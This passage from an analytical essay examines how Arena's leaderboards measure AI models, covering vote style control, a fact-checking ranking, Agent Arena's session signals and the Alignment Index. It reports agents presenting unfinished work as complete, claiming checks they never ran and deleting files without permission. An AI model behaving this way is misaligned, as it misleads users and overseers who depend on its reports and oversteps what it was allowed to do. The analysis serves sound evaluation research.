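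The argument also depends on readers treating the ranking as a measure of preference, and many want it to measure more than that. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) described Chatbot Arena as the go-to leaderboard for ranking the most capable AI systems. Willison commented that some features its voters like, such as bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, may have little to do with a model's underlying quality. Style control partly adjusts for lists and length, but it does not correct for the voter who believed the wrong date.

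### Comparing votes with checked facts

A direct test of style control would compare the adjusted and unadjusted rankings with a separate measure of accuracy. Independent analyses of released votes have examined related questions. Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted French votes for style and measured how far models moved in the ranking, but a large move does not mean the new order is more accurate. Li and colleagues found that correctness helped predict votes on mathematics and logic questions, but did not test whether style control strengthened that connection.

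Arena came closest to a validity test in July 2026, when it introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. It took a random sample of battles, divided each answer into individual claims, and kept those that were objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. "The current US president is 82 years old" would qualify, even if false, but "the president is doing a good job" would not. AI agents then searched the web and estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena calibrated these estimates against a set of verified annotations.

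Each battle gets a factual result as well as a vote. When both answers contain checkable claims, the result for answer A is

σ((average truth probability of A − average truth probability of B)/T)

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model and T is a constant that gives the factual results the same variance as the votes. Arena then chooses the models' strengths to make the following as small as possible, apart from a small penalty that keeps the estimates stable:

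(1 − w) × loss on the votes + w × loss on the factual results

Arena's combined ranking depends only on votes when the weight w is 0 and only on facts when w is 1. The default is 0.25.

Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. Text answers averaged five claims, of which 87% were true, and search answers averaged nearly ten, of which 89% were true. If errors occurred independently, about half of text answers with five claims and more than two-thirds of search answers with ten claims would contain at least one false claim. The real shares are probably lower, because false claims tend to occur together in the same answers.

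The preference and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation, and Arena called them "largely orthogonal", meaning mostly unrelated. This is the best evidence that Arena's preference scores are a poor substitute for an accuracy ranking. It doesn't show whether style control helps, because Arena didn't report whether these preference scores included it and didn't compare scores with and without it to the factuality scores.

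A weak correlation also doesn't prove that voters were fooled. In about a quarter of the text battles, neither answer contained a checkable claim, and there is no reason to expect votes on a poem or a joke to track factual accuracy. A model that refuses to say anything informative makes no false claims but deserves to lose votes. Voters may also have had good reasons to prefer a more helpful answer with a minor error. Arena described a case closer to substitution, in which a long answer full of facts seems comprehensive and wins the vote but contains errors.

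Giving more weight to facts changed the ranking differently from how style control had changed it. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. In 2024, style control had lowered GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. This contrast is a reason not to assume that a model that gains from style control is also more factual. It doesn't show that the 2024 adjustment was wrong, because the models are two years apart.

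A company's preference scores can also rise without a matching improvement in accuracy. Scores rose over time for nearly every company, but Arena found that only OpenAI's flagship models also improved steadily in factuality. The Gemini 2.5 models were still Google's most factual. These trends don't show that the companies traded accuracy for style, because newer models may have won votes by writing better code or following instructions more closely.

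The factual score also has weaknesses. It uses the average truth of the claims, so an answer with two false claims out of 20 beats an answer with one out of five, despite having more errors. As described, the average also gives a wrong middle name the same weight as a wrong drug dose. If only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties when its claims are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false, so an answer can avoid factual losses by making no checkable claims. Arena relies on the votes to penalize such answers. AI agents check the claims, and they may accept a false claim that many websites repeat.

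### Fitting models to the voters

A developer who can see how voters respond can fit a model to their tastes without making it more accurate. Singh and colleagues criticized Arena for letting some companies test private versions of their models and choose which results to disclose, and for giving companies unequal access to voting data. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to Arena, as they acknowledge in the paper.

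Private testing can raise a score in two ways. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and the measured score of each has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, through luck alone. If the company releases that version, new votes should gradually remove the error. But if the versions differ in tone or formatting, and the company releases the one voters like best, the advantage will last.

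Style control removes much of the benefit of choosing the version with the longest answers, but not the benefit of choosing the most assertive one. The text leaderboard now shows style-controlled scores by default, so developers who select models by those scores have less reason to add length and more reason to look for cues the regression leaves out.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed parts of the criticism. It pointed out that the site's policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that the site lists results only for publicly available models. It also rejected the suggestion that training on Arena data could improve performance on the site by 112%. That figure came from the Arena-Hard benchmark, which involves no human votes.

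LMArena was right that an LLM judge's approval does not establish how people would vote, but its objection to the experiment doesn't show that fitting a model to voters is difficult. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick had already ranked far above the version Meta released, based on human votes.

Arena also has a commercial interest in how people see its rankings. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. In October 2026, Arena announced a $200 million investment that valued the company at $3.1 billion. If its customers include companies whose models it ranks, Arena may have a conflict of interest when choosing what to measure and which adjustments to apply by default. This is a reason to want independent checks, but not evidence that Arena has favored anyone.

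### Judging agents by what happens during the work

Arena has also begun to rank models without asking people to compare two answers. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for models that carry out longer tasks with tools such as web search and a command line. Users work with one agent, whose model is chosen at random (Arena, 2026), and Arena measures what happens in the session.

The main score began as an average of five signals:

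- whether the user clicked to approve or disapprove of the result
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent successfully acted on corrections
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that did not exist

By November, according to Arena's guide to Agent Mode, there were four signals. The one about nonexistent tools was no longer among them.

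For each signal, a model's score is roughly

average result in its sessions − average result across all models

Each model counts equally in the second average, and recent sessions count more than old ones. Because the score is relative to the other models, it can fall when a stronger model joins, even if the model's own behavior hasn't changed.

If users chose their own models, a model popular with programmers might look better or worse only because it received different tasks. Arena assigns models at random, so a large difference in approval is probably due to the models. But it randomizes the whole model, so accuracy, tone and layout vary together. If a cheerful, confident agent gets more praise, the experiment shows that the agent caused the increase, but not whether its work deserved it.

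Missed errors can therefore affect these signals as they affect votes. Suppose one agent finishes 70% of its tasks and presents the rest as finished too. Users approve 95% of the finished tasks and, because they don't notice the problem, 60% of the unfinished ones. The agent's approval rate is 84.5%. Another agent finishes 80% of its tasks and admits when it hasn't finished, so users approve 95% of its finished tasks and only 10% of its unfinished ones. Its approval rate is 78%, so the less capable and less honest agent scores higher.

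Arena saw agents in its own data present incomplete work as complete, which it called "bluffing". It considered this rarer but more consequential than openly leaving part of a task undone. It also described "bluster", in which an agent sounds firm when a user first challenges it but gives way under further pressure. About 17,000 of the tasks in a single week involved research or looking things up, where a user may have no easy way to recognize a wrong result.

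Arena has changed two of the signals since the launch, including the one for corrections, which originally gave an agent credit for fixing a mistake but none for avoiding it. In September, according to the changelog, Arena began evaluating every turn it could judge, so an agent also gets credit for being right the first time. This is fairer to agents that need few corrections. But users don't correct errors they haven't noticed, and if a turn without a correction usually counts as a success, missed errors will raise the score.

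The signal for failed commands depends less on the user's judgment. Arena originally identified failures with simple rules, which sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a mistake and missed errors in chains of commands. In October it replaced them with an LLM judge that assesses each command by its purpose and result. It also began to count failures per command, because the old score left out sessions in which nothing went wrong. These changes made the signal a better measure of how reliably an agent uses the command line, but an agent can run every command correctly and still report a false fact.

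Who gives feedback may also affect the ranking, since many users may never click a button or write praise, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Arena also sometimes switches to another model when a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. This helps the user but could hide a weakness of the first model, depending on how Arena scores the rest of the session.

### What the Alignment Index counts

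The Arena Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on October 8, 2026, is a more direct attempt to detect misleading behavior. The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. As Arena's guide defines them, it counts three kinds of failure:

- unauthorized action, which means going beyond what the user asked for or allowed
- false attribution, which means attributing something to the user that contradicts the evidence
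- deceptive completion, which means claiming that a task is complete when it isn't

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and scores improved from one generation to the next. But Arena still found that some frontier models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

Deceptive completion is the category most closely related to the concerns about overall ratings. An agent that falsely reports a successful test may please its user, but the session record can show that it never ran the test. A measure based on such records can detect errors that the user missed, which votes and approval buttons cannot. It works best for claims about the agent's own actions, because the session contains the evidence.

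The index will still miss some failures, and it may miss more for some models than for others. If one agent bluffs in 4% of sessions and is caught half the time, its recorded rate is 2%. An agent that bluffs in only 3% of sessions but is caught 80% of the time looks worse, with a recorded rate of 2.4%. More convincing agents could benefit from this, as assertive answers did when crowd raters looked for errors.

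If a language model labels the failures, as one now does for failed commands, it could also introduce bias. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. That finding concerns choices between responses. The bias may be smaller when a judge compares an agent's claim with a record of what the agent did, because that task depends less on taste, but the judge could still be more lenient toward a model whose reasoning resembles its own.

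The category names can also suggest a broader test of truth than the definitions provide. False attribution covers an agent that wrongly says the user approved a deletion, but not one that credits an invented statistic to the World Bank. If the second agent completes the requested report, takes no unauthorized action and believes the statistic, none of the three categories clearly applies, and the user may well click the approve button.
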